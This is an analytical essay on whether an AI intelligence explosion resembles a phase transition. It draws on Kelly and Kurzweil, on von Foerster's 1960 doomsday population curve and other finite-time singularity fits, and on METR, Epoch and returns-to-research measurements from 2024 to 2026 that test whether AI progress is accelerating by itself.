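Feedback far below the threshold still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the weakly supercritical scenario, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before general intelligence arrives. Someone living through it might not notice a change.

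### How well does the label fit?

The models contain a threshold, and growth is different above it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar condition by adding up all the loops through which better AI technology speeds up its own improvement. The combined strength of these loops corresponds to the exponent p in the growth equation, so progress accelerates by itself only if that strength is above 1.

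The threshold can also belong to the whole system, as a phase transition does. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can be above the threshold even when each one is below it. Suppose two similar laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each improvement at one also leads to 0.3 improvements at the other. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

Most phase transitions are easy to reverse, so I think defenders of the label have a weaker argument than it seems when they say that an intelligence explosion would be hard to reverse.

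An intelligence explosion is more like burning wood than boiling water in that it is hard to reverse. Steam condenses when it cools, but discoveries can't easily be undone, so in the weakly supercritical scenario the capability gained during amplification remains after the amplification stops.

The lack of an agreed order parameter is a more serious problem. Tadepalli's definition of an explosion offers a clear candidate, since it requires the growth rate of AI technology to rise at a sustained proportional rate, which excludes temporary spurts. But growth rates depend on the scale of measurement. In the earlier example, a measure's monthly growth rate rises by ten points every month. The logarithm of that measure grows by about 20% a month after ten months and by only 10% a month after twenty, so on that scale its growth rate is falling. Two people using different scales could study the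 same systems and disagree about whether the order parameter was above zero.

Ord shows that becoming infinite at a finite date is a more robust property. If two measures always grow without bound together, either both have a finite-time singularity or neither does. But most people expect such a singularity never to occur. Burtsev avoids some of the trouble by measuring capability through the falling cost of a fixed set of tasks, but others would have to accept his choice of tasks and the weights he gives them.

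Physicists can also boil water repeatedly and check that it behaves the same way each time, but we know of only one technological civilisation. Earlier upheavals, such as the change from farming to industry, are few and had different causes, so they can't show that this threshold reliably produces this behaviour.

Bottlenecks make the threshold even less sharp. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the feedback can weaken as it speeds up, because research runs short of human judgement, computing power for experiments, or data. Progress in algorithms might even accelerate while progress in the capabilities they produce does not. The feedback loops also run at very different speeds. In Ord's examples, redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, improving its training takes months, and developing a new way to print chips takes decades. A fast loop could pass the threshold and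 run out of possible improvements before a slow one had completed a single round. The transition in AI research could therefore be spread out, much as many alloys melt over a range of temperatures because they are mixtures.

"Critical threshold" is therefore a better name than "phase transition". Mathematicians would call it a bifurcation, a change in how an equation's solutions behave when one of its parameters passes a certain value. Unlike a phase transition, a bifurcation doesn't require an enormous number of interacting parts. Changing the name barely weakens the case for an intelligence explosion, because that case depends on there being a threshold, not on the physics of phase transitions.

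### Is the singularity always near?

A real threshold should occur at a particular time. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay in The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that the singularity doesn't. Exponential growth on an ordinary chart seems to shoot upwards at the right-hand edge, but if you extend the chart by ten years, that steep section flattens and a new one appears at the new edge. Kelly argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a chart in 1800, he would have concluded that the singularity was happening then.

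He is right about exponentials. If a quantity doubles every 20 years, moving 20 years ahead and halving every value gives back the original curve, so no point on it is special.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, accepts that an exponential looks the same everywhere but argues that its consequences differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand people cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 20 million, which looked identical on the curve but mattered far more. This is reasonable, but it makes the threshold depend on social effects rather than on the curve itself, so somebody has to say which level is transformative and why.

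Kelly's argument fails for hyperbolic growth. In the earlier example, where A = 20/(20 − t), the growth rate is 5% a year at the start, 10% at year 10 and 100% at year 19. The time left on this curve is 1 divided by the growth rate, so people making the calculation at those three dates would find 20 years, 10 years and one year left, and would all predict a singularity in year 20. Part of Kelly's argument survives, because the singularity is always two current doubling times away and may feel equally near to everyone, even though its date is fixed. Whether any real quantity follows such a curve for long enough to make the date useful is a separate question.

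Kelly confuses exponential with hyperbolic growth in his main example, a chart by Kurzweil. The chart plots the intervals between major events in the history of life and technology against time before the present, with logarithmic scales on both axes. Kelly reads its straight line as exponential growth, but if the intervals shrink in proportion to the time remaining before some date, the rate of events grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at that date. Whoever draws the chart chooses that date in advance by measuring time back from the present. Kurzweil also rejects extending the line to the present.

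Kelly's other argument is that people inside a transition can't perceive it. He suggests that the first people to talk didn't notice they had acquired language. This agrees with the slow start in Burtsev's model, but it goes too far. A thermometer can show that water is about to boil. Researchers could similarly measure how much each gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, and compare that with how quickly the research is getting harder.

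When a reader of his newsletter objected that phase transitions aren't about rates of change, Kelly agreed. He admitted that he had conflated an intelligence explosion with the transition it was supposed to cause, and added that a phase transition could come "any day now". The reader had defined phase transitions by symmetry breaking, which is too narrow. Iron breaks a symmetry when it cools, because its atoms settle on one of many equally possible directions, but water doesn't break one when it boils.

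### Three uses of the phrase

"Phase transition" is often a metaphor for any sudden break. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that "no phase transition, no inflection point" has appeared in AI self-improvement, and its argument would be the same without the physics. In *Towards Sustainable Future by Transition to the Next Level Civilisation*, Kirilyuk identifies the singularity with a "generalised phase transition" of civilisation and accompanies the claim with equations. The equations come from his own universal theory of complexity, which he also credits with solving problems in quantum mechanics and consciousness, so they lend the claim little support.

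Other writers mean a change of growth regime and date it by a vertical asymptote. Kendiukhov lets the asymptote stand for various kinds of sudden break, including phase transitions. He quotes the physicists Johansen and Sornette, who wrote in 2001 that singularities are idealisations that don't exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition". Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Socio-technological Singularity* similarly recommends plotting 1 divided by the growing quantity, which gives a falling straight line if growth is hyperbolic, and treating the date when the line reaches zero as a possible crisis point.

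The asymptote is a poor guide to when the regime changes. In Kendiukhov's example, growth turns hyperbolic when AI starts designing itself at year ten, about two years before the asymptote. Nothing jumps at year ten. AI grows by about 59% a year just before and just after the change, and the rate starts to climb only after that.

The formal claim is that a measurable feedback has a critical strength, and that progress behaves differently above and below it. Burtsev makes this claim, as do Cunningham and colleagues, though Burtsev calls it a "stability transition". This is the most useful of these meanings because it could be false of the world at a given time, and the rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues puts today's feedback below the threshold.

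### Does a ceiling follow?

Whether a ceiling lies beyond a phase transition depends on the material. Iron becomes magnetic through a phase transition, and its magnetisation reaches a maximum when all its atoms point the same way. Boiling is also a phase transition, but steam has no comparable limit just above the boiling point and can be heated further in a strong enough vessel.

Research can also have a threshold without a ceiling. Burtsev's threshold depends on how strong feedback is relative to the rate at which progress is getting harder at the current level of capability. If progress kept getting harder at a constant rate forever, there would be no ceiling, but there could still be a threshold. He adds a frontier as a separate assumption and warns against reading it as a final limit, because a new architecture or a scientific advance could move it and start another episode of amplification.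 A civilisation might then go through several such transitions, so saying that it was ten years past its singularity would require choosing which transition to count from.

A threshold doesn't guarantee a quick approach to a ceiling either, even where one exists. In the weakly supercritical scenario, capability is only about halfway to the frontier ten years after the reproduction number passes 1. Extending the same equation gives roughly 150 years for capability to rise from 80% of the frontier to 99%. In the rapid scenario, the same rise takes about half a year. The frontier is the same in both scenarios, but only in the rapid one would a civilisation have almost nothing left to discover after a decade.

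## What became of earlier curves that pointed to infinity?

The best-known of these curves, from a 1960 paper, predicted that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive that autumn, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), and the population was growing by less than 1% a year.

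The curve is the work of three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, and fruit flies in a milk bottle do follow a logistic curve. The three authors argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population can form stronger coalitions against the hazards of nature, so its growth rate may rise with its size. Their best fit was

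N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is practically the hyperbola of the earlier examples, with a growth rate of about 1 divided by the number of years left. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, which is remarkably little for two thousand years of history.

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Cohen also pointed out that the fit gives the date an error of five and a half years either way. The forecast fails even if we move the infinite date to 2032, the late end of that range, and keep the rest of the formula, because there should then have been about 33 billion people in November 2026.

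### Ahead of schedule for thirty years

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% |

For a long time the formula's forecasts looked too low. In 1975 *Science* published an article on whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 it published Stuart Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The economist Javier Birchenall looked back on the forecast in *Science* in October 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports that he found the hyperbola had done better than conventional demographic projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth in the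 1960s and 1970s.

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts the real population still ahead of the formula's prediction at the halfway point in 1994. These accounts differ little, since the real and predicted population curves cross at about that time.

But the formula had gone wrong much earlier. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts the peak in the population's growth rate at about 2.3% a year in 1963, three years after the paper appeared. The formula required about 1.5% that year, so the real population pulled ahead of it. After that, the real growth rate fell while the required rate kept rising, and the two crossed in the mid-1970s. The real population still stayed above the formula's for almost twenty more years because of its earlier lead. Anyone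 who checked the formula by comparing totals would therefore have seen no shortfall for three decades after population growth stopped accelerating.

By 2020 the formula required growth of more than 14% a year, which no population can achieve through births. Few countries have ever grown by more than about 4% a year through births alone, and the formula passed that rate in 2002. The formula has the flaw that Ord describes, feedback without delay, but a new person needs roughly twenty years to grow up before contributing many ideas or any children.

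### Why population growth slowed

Demographers explain the slowdown by the demographic transition. Before the modern period, most societies had high birth and death rates, and their populations grew slowly. Better medicine, sanitation and nutrition then cut the death rate, especially among children. Parents kept having large families for some decades, so populations grew very fast. Later the birth rate fell too, and growth slowed again. IBTimes UK lists contraception, education and jobs for women, and the move to cities as the usual reasons for the fall in births.

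In 1960 much of the world was in the fast middle stage. The Slovenian report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* relays Cohen's verdict that von Foerster's picture was right at the moment it stopped being right. Cohen adds that nobody could have known this at the time.

To prevent their doomsday, von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to a little over two children. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, as MacEachern notes in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). China did limit family size, but most of the change happened without any global mechanism, because couples wanted fewer children.

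So population growth slowed because a link inside the feedback loop changed, not because it hit a physical limit. Food production kept up, and people on average became richer. Greater wealth had once allowed people to raise more children, but eventually it was associated with having fewer. In the capped equation of the earlier section, growth follows its old rule almost exactly until a ceiling is close, whereas population stopped following its old rule at about three billion and is still rising. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, a figure that the formula predicted for around the start of 2009.

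Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe his own forecast, and the paper's subtitle gives the date only on the condition that population "grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". He and his co-authors also ran the formula backwards for fun and found that the first human being lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, complains that Birchenall overlooks this tongue-in-cheek side, and that von Foerster expected society or nature to keep the population within bounds. Rocha is probably right about von Foerster, but the equation could mislead people even if he was joking. When mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", von Foerster and his co-authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusions,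 and for decades textbooks cited the equation mostly at face value.

### Other curves and their dates

Later writers fitted similar curves to other records. One record is a list of 27 turning points that Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis used, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. Another is the Russian physicist Alexander Panov's list of 20 revolutions in the history of life and civilisation. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give the rate at which the turning points arrive, in events per year, as

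- 2.054/(2029 − t) for the Kurzweil–Modis list
- 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's list

Panov's own earlier calculation had put the date at about 2004.

These formulas can be roughly checked. Adding up the first one from 2000 to the start of 2026 gives between four and five new turning points, each supposedly comparable to the invention of agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, but it is hard to name them. The choice depends heavily on who draws up the list; an enthusiast could propose the smartphone, gene editing and large language models. The existing list also combines separate events into single entries, such as the invention of zero and the fall of Rome. Bellina and colleagues date the entry containing the structure of DNA and the transistor to 50 years before 2020, or 1970, though both belong to the years around 1950. A twenty-year error is negligible for an entry as old as the Milky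 Way, but it is more than twice as long as the time from 2020 to the supposed singularity.

Curves fitted to economic data have also produced singularity dates. Bellina and colleagues mention one that the sociologist Andrey Korotayev fitted to economic output, with a singularity in 2005, and they regard its closeness to the financial crisis of 2008 as a coincidence. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, combined data on population, economic output and share prices. They fitted power laws, some with oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches, and arrived at 2052, give or take ten years.

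David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a growth equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The equation includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. In the median case, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman doesn't expect this to happen, and takes the infinity as a sign that growth has been unstable and could again change quickly.

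| Curve | Data | Date of the infinite value |
|---|---|---|
| Panov | 20 revolutions in life and civilisation | about 2004, or 2027 in a later fit |
| Korotayev | economic output | 2005 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | world population, year 1 to 1958 | 2026 ± 5.5 years |
| Kurzweil–Modis list | 27 turning points | 2029 |
| Johansen and Sornette | population, output, share prices | 2052 ± 10 years |
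| Roodman | world output since 10,000 BCE | 2047 (median) |

The dates lie within half a century of each other, but this is weak evidence for them because they rest on overlapping records. More people produce more output, and major changes in farming and industry appear in all the lists. A hyperbola also always reaches infinity soon after a period of fast growth. Growth of 2% a year, for example, gives a date fifty years ahead. Any data that end in the fast-growing twentieth century will therefore tend to give a date in the twenty-first.

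### Would an earlier observer have seen the same thing?

Finding a singularity just ahead of us means little if people in other periods would also have found one just ahead of them. Bellina and colleagues claim that they would have, based on population data. In their account, Charlemagne, with data up to the year 800, would have projected a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon would have projected one only 30 years ahead.

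This misreads the 1960 paper. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Those numbers are the errors in the predicted date, not the time from the observer to the singularity. Charlemagne would have put it between about 1727 and 2327, at least nine centuries after his own time. The paper presents this as support for its formula, since the predictions close in on one date as more data arrive, but it doesn't show the calculation.

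Birchenall points out that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic population growth would have expected the population to reach its present size by the year 1000. If we assume hyperbolic growth and about 200 million people in 200 BCE, the curve reaches infinity around 1030, a thousand years too early. Population had grown faster in the millennia before the Common Era than in the first millennium after it, but the enormous numbers of the last few centuries hide that slowdown on most charts. The hyperbola's constants have therefore changed before, and the very good fit from the time of Christ to 1958 depends partly on where the data begin.

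Bellina and colleagues are right that the estimated date depends heavily on the last observation. Their own dates differ from earlier ones only because they used newer data.

### One smooth curve or several?

*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fits two million years of world output with three periods of exponential growth rather than a hyperbola: hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew about a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before, and each period enlarged it by a factor of a few hundred. On this view, the growth rate is constant within each period, and a hyperbola appears only when one smooth curve is drawn through all three.

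Hanson's description has no date at which output becomes infinite, but if another mode followed the pattern, world output would double in a matter of days. Hanson says his data suggest this only weakly, which seems fair for a pattern with three modes and two transitions. His account fits a sharp transition better than the hyperbola does, but it gives no reason to expect a ceiling, since each earlier transition led to more growth.

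Modis and Kurzweil drew opposite conclusions from almost the same turning points. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis compared exponential and logistic curves and preferred the logistic, which puts us near the midpoint, where change is fastest. He therefore expects turning points to become rarer from now on. As the capped equation showed, the same data can support both conclusions.

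Modis's logistic curve has the horizontal asymptote that age equivalence requires, but its timescale is too long. The curve is symmetrical, so the second half of the rise takes as long as the first, which began with the Big Bang. A civilisation ten years past the midpoint therefore still has nearly half of its development ahead of it.

The data set that counts inventions most directly shows no singularity. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of US patents grew very quickly until about 1860 and exponentially after that. Patent offices label each invention with codes for the technologies it uses, and the number of different codes grew only linearly until 1980. Bellina and colleagues explain both facts with a model in which inventors recombine existing technologies. Patents are an imperfect measure of technology, because a patent for a toothbrush counts as much as one for a jet engine.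 Still, a hyperbolic curve fits the number of people much better than the number of inventions, which should trouble anyone who argues that technological progress is hyperbolic.

Bellina and colleagues also show that different mechanisms can produce a hyperbola. In their population model, growth depends on the number of possible pairs of people. In their model of the turning points, growth depends on all possible combinations of earlier developments, and the hyperbola describes the rate of new events rather than their total. We therefore can't tell from the shape of a curve what drives the growth or what might stop it.

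### Two readings of a missed date

When a curve reaches infinity at a date that passes uneventfully, we can conclude that the model failed. Panov and Korotayev instead think the curve correctly identifies a turning point in history, an inflection after which development slows, and that only the infinity is unreal. Korotayev concludes that we should expect a long-term slowdown after the singularity, not explosive technological growth near it.

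Population growth did slow down, which seems to support them, but it slowed long before the predicted date. The growth rate peaked in 1963, more than sixty years before the curve was due to reach infinity in 2026, and the number of people added each year peaked around 1989, nearly forty years before that date. Johansen and Sornette put the peak in population growth at 1970, about eighty years before their singularity. They explain the gap by saying that in a finite system the transition is rounded off and begins early, much as a small cluster of molecules changes phase over a range of temperatures. That may be true, but if the transition can begin eighty years early, the date of the singularity isn't very useful for predicting it.

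A weaker version of this reading can't fail, because nothing on Earth can become infinite and growth must therefore slow down before the infinite date. But we would know that without fitting a curve. Bellina and colleagues also object that the equations in these fits contain no limiting factor, such as scarce resources or smaller families, so we can't use the date to predict when such a factor will take effect. If we run the same models in discrete time steps, they pass the date without any break.

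The simpler interpretation is therefore better. The model described a period of accelerating growth well, but the date at which its curve reached infinity had nothing to do with when or why that period ended.

### Cities that reset the clock

A third possibility is that growth approaches a singularity, avoids it through innovation, and then heads for the next one. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo, Helbing and colleagues (2007) found that wages, patents and economic output rise faster than a city's population. At a typical exponent of 1.15, a city with twice as many people produces about 2.2 times as much. If this output drives further growth, the city's population follows a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. The city would run out of resources before that point and then stagnate or collapse, unless a major innovation changed the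 conditions and started a new curve.

Each innovation postpones the singularity, but the next innovation has to come sooner. With an exponent of 1.15, and ignoring upkeep, a city that has grown a thousandfold has about a third as long before its next singularity as it had at its original size.

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, apply this to whole civilisations. A civilisation that has become one connected global city would eventually need innovations faster than it could produce them, and would collapse, which they call burnout. If it understood its situation in time, it could instead give up growth and aim for stability. Neither kind of civilisation would spread through space, which they suggest could explain why we have seen no aliens. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, argues that a terminal growth spiral began around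 1700 and resembles the development of a cancer.

Growth on a hyperbolic curve doesn't have to end in innovation or collapse. World population left such a curve because birth rates fell, which didn't require anyone to understand the danger first. Bettencourt and colleagues also compared cities of different sizes, which is weak evidence about how one city changes as it grows. Wong and Bartlett assume that innovation can't keep speeding up, whereas people who expect an intelligence explosion think AI will speed it up enormously.

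Their stable civilisations bear on age equivalence because the technology of such a civilisation might hardly change in a million years, so an old one need not be more advanced than a young one. But these civilisations would have stopped by choice rather than at a common ceiling, so two of them could stop at very different levels.

### What changes when researchers can be copied?

In the population story, more people had more ideas, the ideas produced more wealth, and the wealth supported more people. Alexander (2019) argues in the blog essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* that population growth had been driving technological growth and that the loop broke when population growth slowed. Industrial machinery made up for some of the loss, but societies no longer turned their wealth into new researchers as quickly. AI could restore the loop because it might turn money into researchers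 directly.

Population growth slowed in the 1960s because people had smaller families as they became richer. That cause has no obvious counterpart in AI, which is a good reason not to treat von Foerster's missed date as a refutation of an intelligence explosion. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, but a company can quickly copy a trained AI system to any suitable computer.

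Copying removes only one obstacle, however. Every copy needs chips and electricity, and a thousand copies may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiment to finish. Whether progress accelerates by itself still depends on the returns parameter, r. Somebody also has to keep spending the proceeds on more computing power, and investors could lose interest or governments could decide that slower progress is safer. The population curve failed because very many couples decided, over several decades, to have fewer children. Far fewer people control the largest investments in AI, so they could change course much faster, and could also change back faster.

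We shouldn't count every curve in the table as a separate failure, because the records overlap and four of the dates are still in the future. Population growth did accelerate over many centuries, so the history doesn't show that self-reinforcing growth is an illusion.

It does show that a good fit is little help in predicting when such growth will end. Nothing in two thousand years of data indicated that the growth rate would peak three years later, and the change didn't show in the totals for another thirty. For AI, it would be safer to watch the growth rate and the strength of each link in the feedback than to check whether capability is still on the curve.

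The way population growth slowed also counts against age equivalence, which requires research to stay very fast until almost nothing is left to discover. Population stopped accelerating for a reason not in the equation, without reaching any physical limit, and has been growing more and more slowly for sixty years. If AI research did the same, a civilisation ten years past its singularity might be far ahead of ours but still well below the ceiling.

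## Do measurements from 2024 to 2026 show a self-sustaining acceleration?

AI progress sped up around 2024, but measurements don't show that it has kept speeding up since then, as it would in a self-sustaining acceleration. Researchers have also tried to measure the feedback directly. A rough estimate from September 2026 puts it at a little over half the strength an explosion needs.

Each kind of growth predicts different doubling times.

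| Kind of growth | Doubling times | Line on a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | stay the same | straight |
| Exponential with one speed-up | drop once, then stay the same | straight with a single bend |
| Hyperbolic | keep shrinking | steeper and steeper |
| Logistic | lengthen towards the ceiling | flattens out |

A single speed-up looks like hyperbolic growth if we compare only an early period with a late one. More money, more chips or a better training method could each cause a single speed-up without any feedback from AI to research. Lengthening doubling times would suggest a ceiling, but there could be a ceiling even if they aren't lengthening. In the earlier section's capped equation, growth hardly slowed until it was close to the ceiling.

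### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then fit a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert five hours, however long the model itself takes.

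Tadepalli quotes METR's doubling times for two periods. The third doubling time comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a warning whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

| Period | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 162–223 days |
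| since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days |
| since 2024 | about 3 months | not given |

The speed-up is probably real, but these figures don't show whether it was a one-time increase in the growth rate or the start of hyperbolic growth. The recent values are too uncertain to show whether the doubling time has kept falling since 2024, as it would in hyperbolic growth. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's (2026) range is 2.3 times the estimate, a difference of 1.2 doublings, or about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate. METR also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the human times for the rest.

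The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. That is a 21% drop, almost as large as the 24% by which each doubling time shrinks in the explosion that Chan and colleagues model.

The longest measured time horizons are the least reliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. If a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks in a test, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Its March 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview gave a result of 16 hours or more.

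That was well ahead of the older trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee calculates that the 2019–2025 trend would have put the best horizon at a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. But with a steady doubling time of three months, the horizon would also grow from Opus 4.5's five hours and 20 minutes to 16 hours in less than five months, so reaching 16 hours this early doesn't require the doubling time to keep shrinking.

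The best evidence of a recent jump comes from a separate series, which measures time horizons on tasks that a model has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers made a median forecast that the horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that OpenAI's new model probably had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, years ahead of that forecast. However, this is only one model, and it scored so close to the top of the test that the wider range of estimates runs from eight minutes to an hour.

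Even a clear hyperbola in time horizons would need careful interpretation. Tadepalli cites Ord's simple explanation that a model has a constant chance of failing for each hour a task would take a human. If so, the horizon doubles whenever the failure rate halves, and an infinite horizon would be one of the harmless infinities that come from the choice of measure.

Growing computing power also accounts for much of the trend. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more training compute (the computation used to train a model). If that share is right, software alone would have doubled the horizon about every nine months since 2023, instead of every four months. A software-only explosion would have to accelerate without the extra compute.

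### A steadier index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines the results of many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

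A constant yearly gain in points corresponds roughly to exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues find from Epoch's data that the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of *e*, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. The best models have therefore improved each year by about as much as ten times more compute would improve them. Hyperbolic growth would have added more points each year than the year before, and the yearly gains of 14, 15 and 16 points differ too little to show that. A single bend in 2024 fits the index better than either a hyperbola or an approaching ceiling.

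Scores on a single test can't show whether progress is accelerating, because no score can exceed 100%. A model that improves from 98% to 99% has halved its errors but gained only one point, and a model that already scores 100% can't show any further progress. A chart of scores will therefore flatten like a logistic curve even if the technology is improving faster than ever. The level at which it flattens is set by the test, so it can't be used to estimate a ceiling on technology.

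### Are the returns to research high enough?

If AI did all AI research, progress would accelerate by itself only if the returns parameter r were above 1. This parameter is the number of times research output doubles for each doubling of input. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a field's software has improved with how fast its workforce has grown. Tadepalli's paper, dated 27 October 2026, adds an estimate to earlier ones by Ege Erdil and colleagues, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and Daniel Eth and Davidson.

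| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none | 1–4 |

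Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The margin above 1 can be narrow. Tadepalli estimates that AI models became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold.

He also ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from the range of published evidence, and 49% of them ended in an explosion. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and come from past AI development. The simulations are more useful for showing that a better measurement of efficiency progress would help most. An explosion followed in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

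Chan and colleagues discuss several reasons why the estimates of r could be wrong. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more compute. In that case, r would be lower if compute stopped growing. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measure the workforce by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

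I think the first of these problems is probably serious. Ho and Whitfill's estimates, averaged over three fields, give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in the growth equation. But λ should be at most 1, and 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. It seems more likely that the researchers also had much more compute.

Compute could matter in another way, because researchers test new ideas by running experiments. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion isn't possible if larger models require proportionally larger experiments. If small experiments remain a good guide to large models, compute may not be a serious obstacle. Nobody has enough data yet to say which condition holds.

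Chan and colleagues use the same averages to calculate how fast a fully automated explosion would proceed if nothing else slowed it. Software quality would take 4.5 months to double at first, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

We can compare this model with Epoch's index. In the model, the first four doublings take just over a year and nearly triple the speed of software progress. If software accounts for about half of the index's rise, the yearly gain would go from 15 points to nearly 30. The actual gain between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year, so AI research isn't in such an explosion now. This doesn't show that r is below 1, because the model assumes that AI does all the research, and people still do much of it.

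### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues do not assume full automation, and ask how much each one-point gain on Epoch's index must raise research productivity for the feedback to sustain itself. They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency (how little compute it takes to reach a given capability) and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points, so research effort must double with every 4.5-point gain, or grow by about 15% per point.

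To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive, which the researchers consider very likely an overestimate. A fourfold gain over 16 points is one doubling every eight points, or about 9% a point. By this estimate, the feedback is about 56% as strong as it needs to be for the acceleration to sustain itself.

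By the formula for feedback below the threshold, 1/(1 − m), feedback of that strength would still eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow about 2.3 times as fast as without feedback. A lasting speed-up in AI progress is therefore not enough to show that the acceleration sustains itself.

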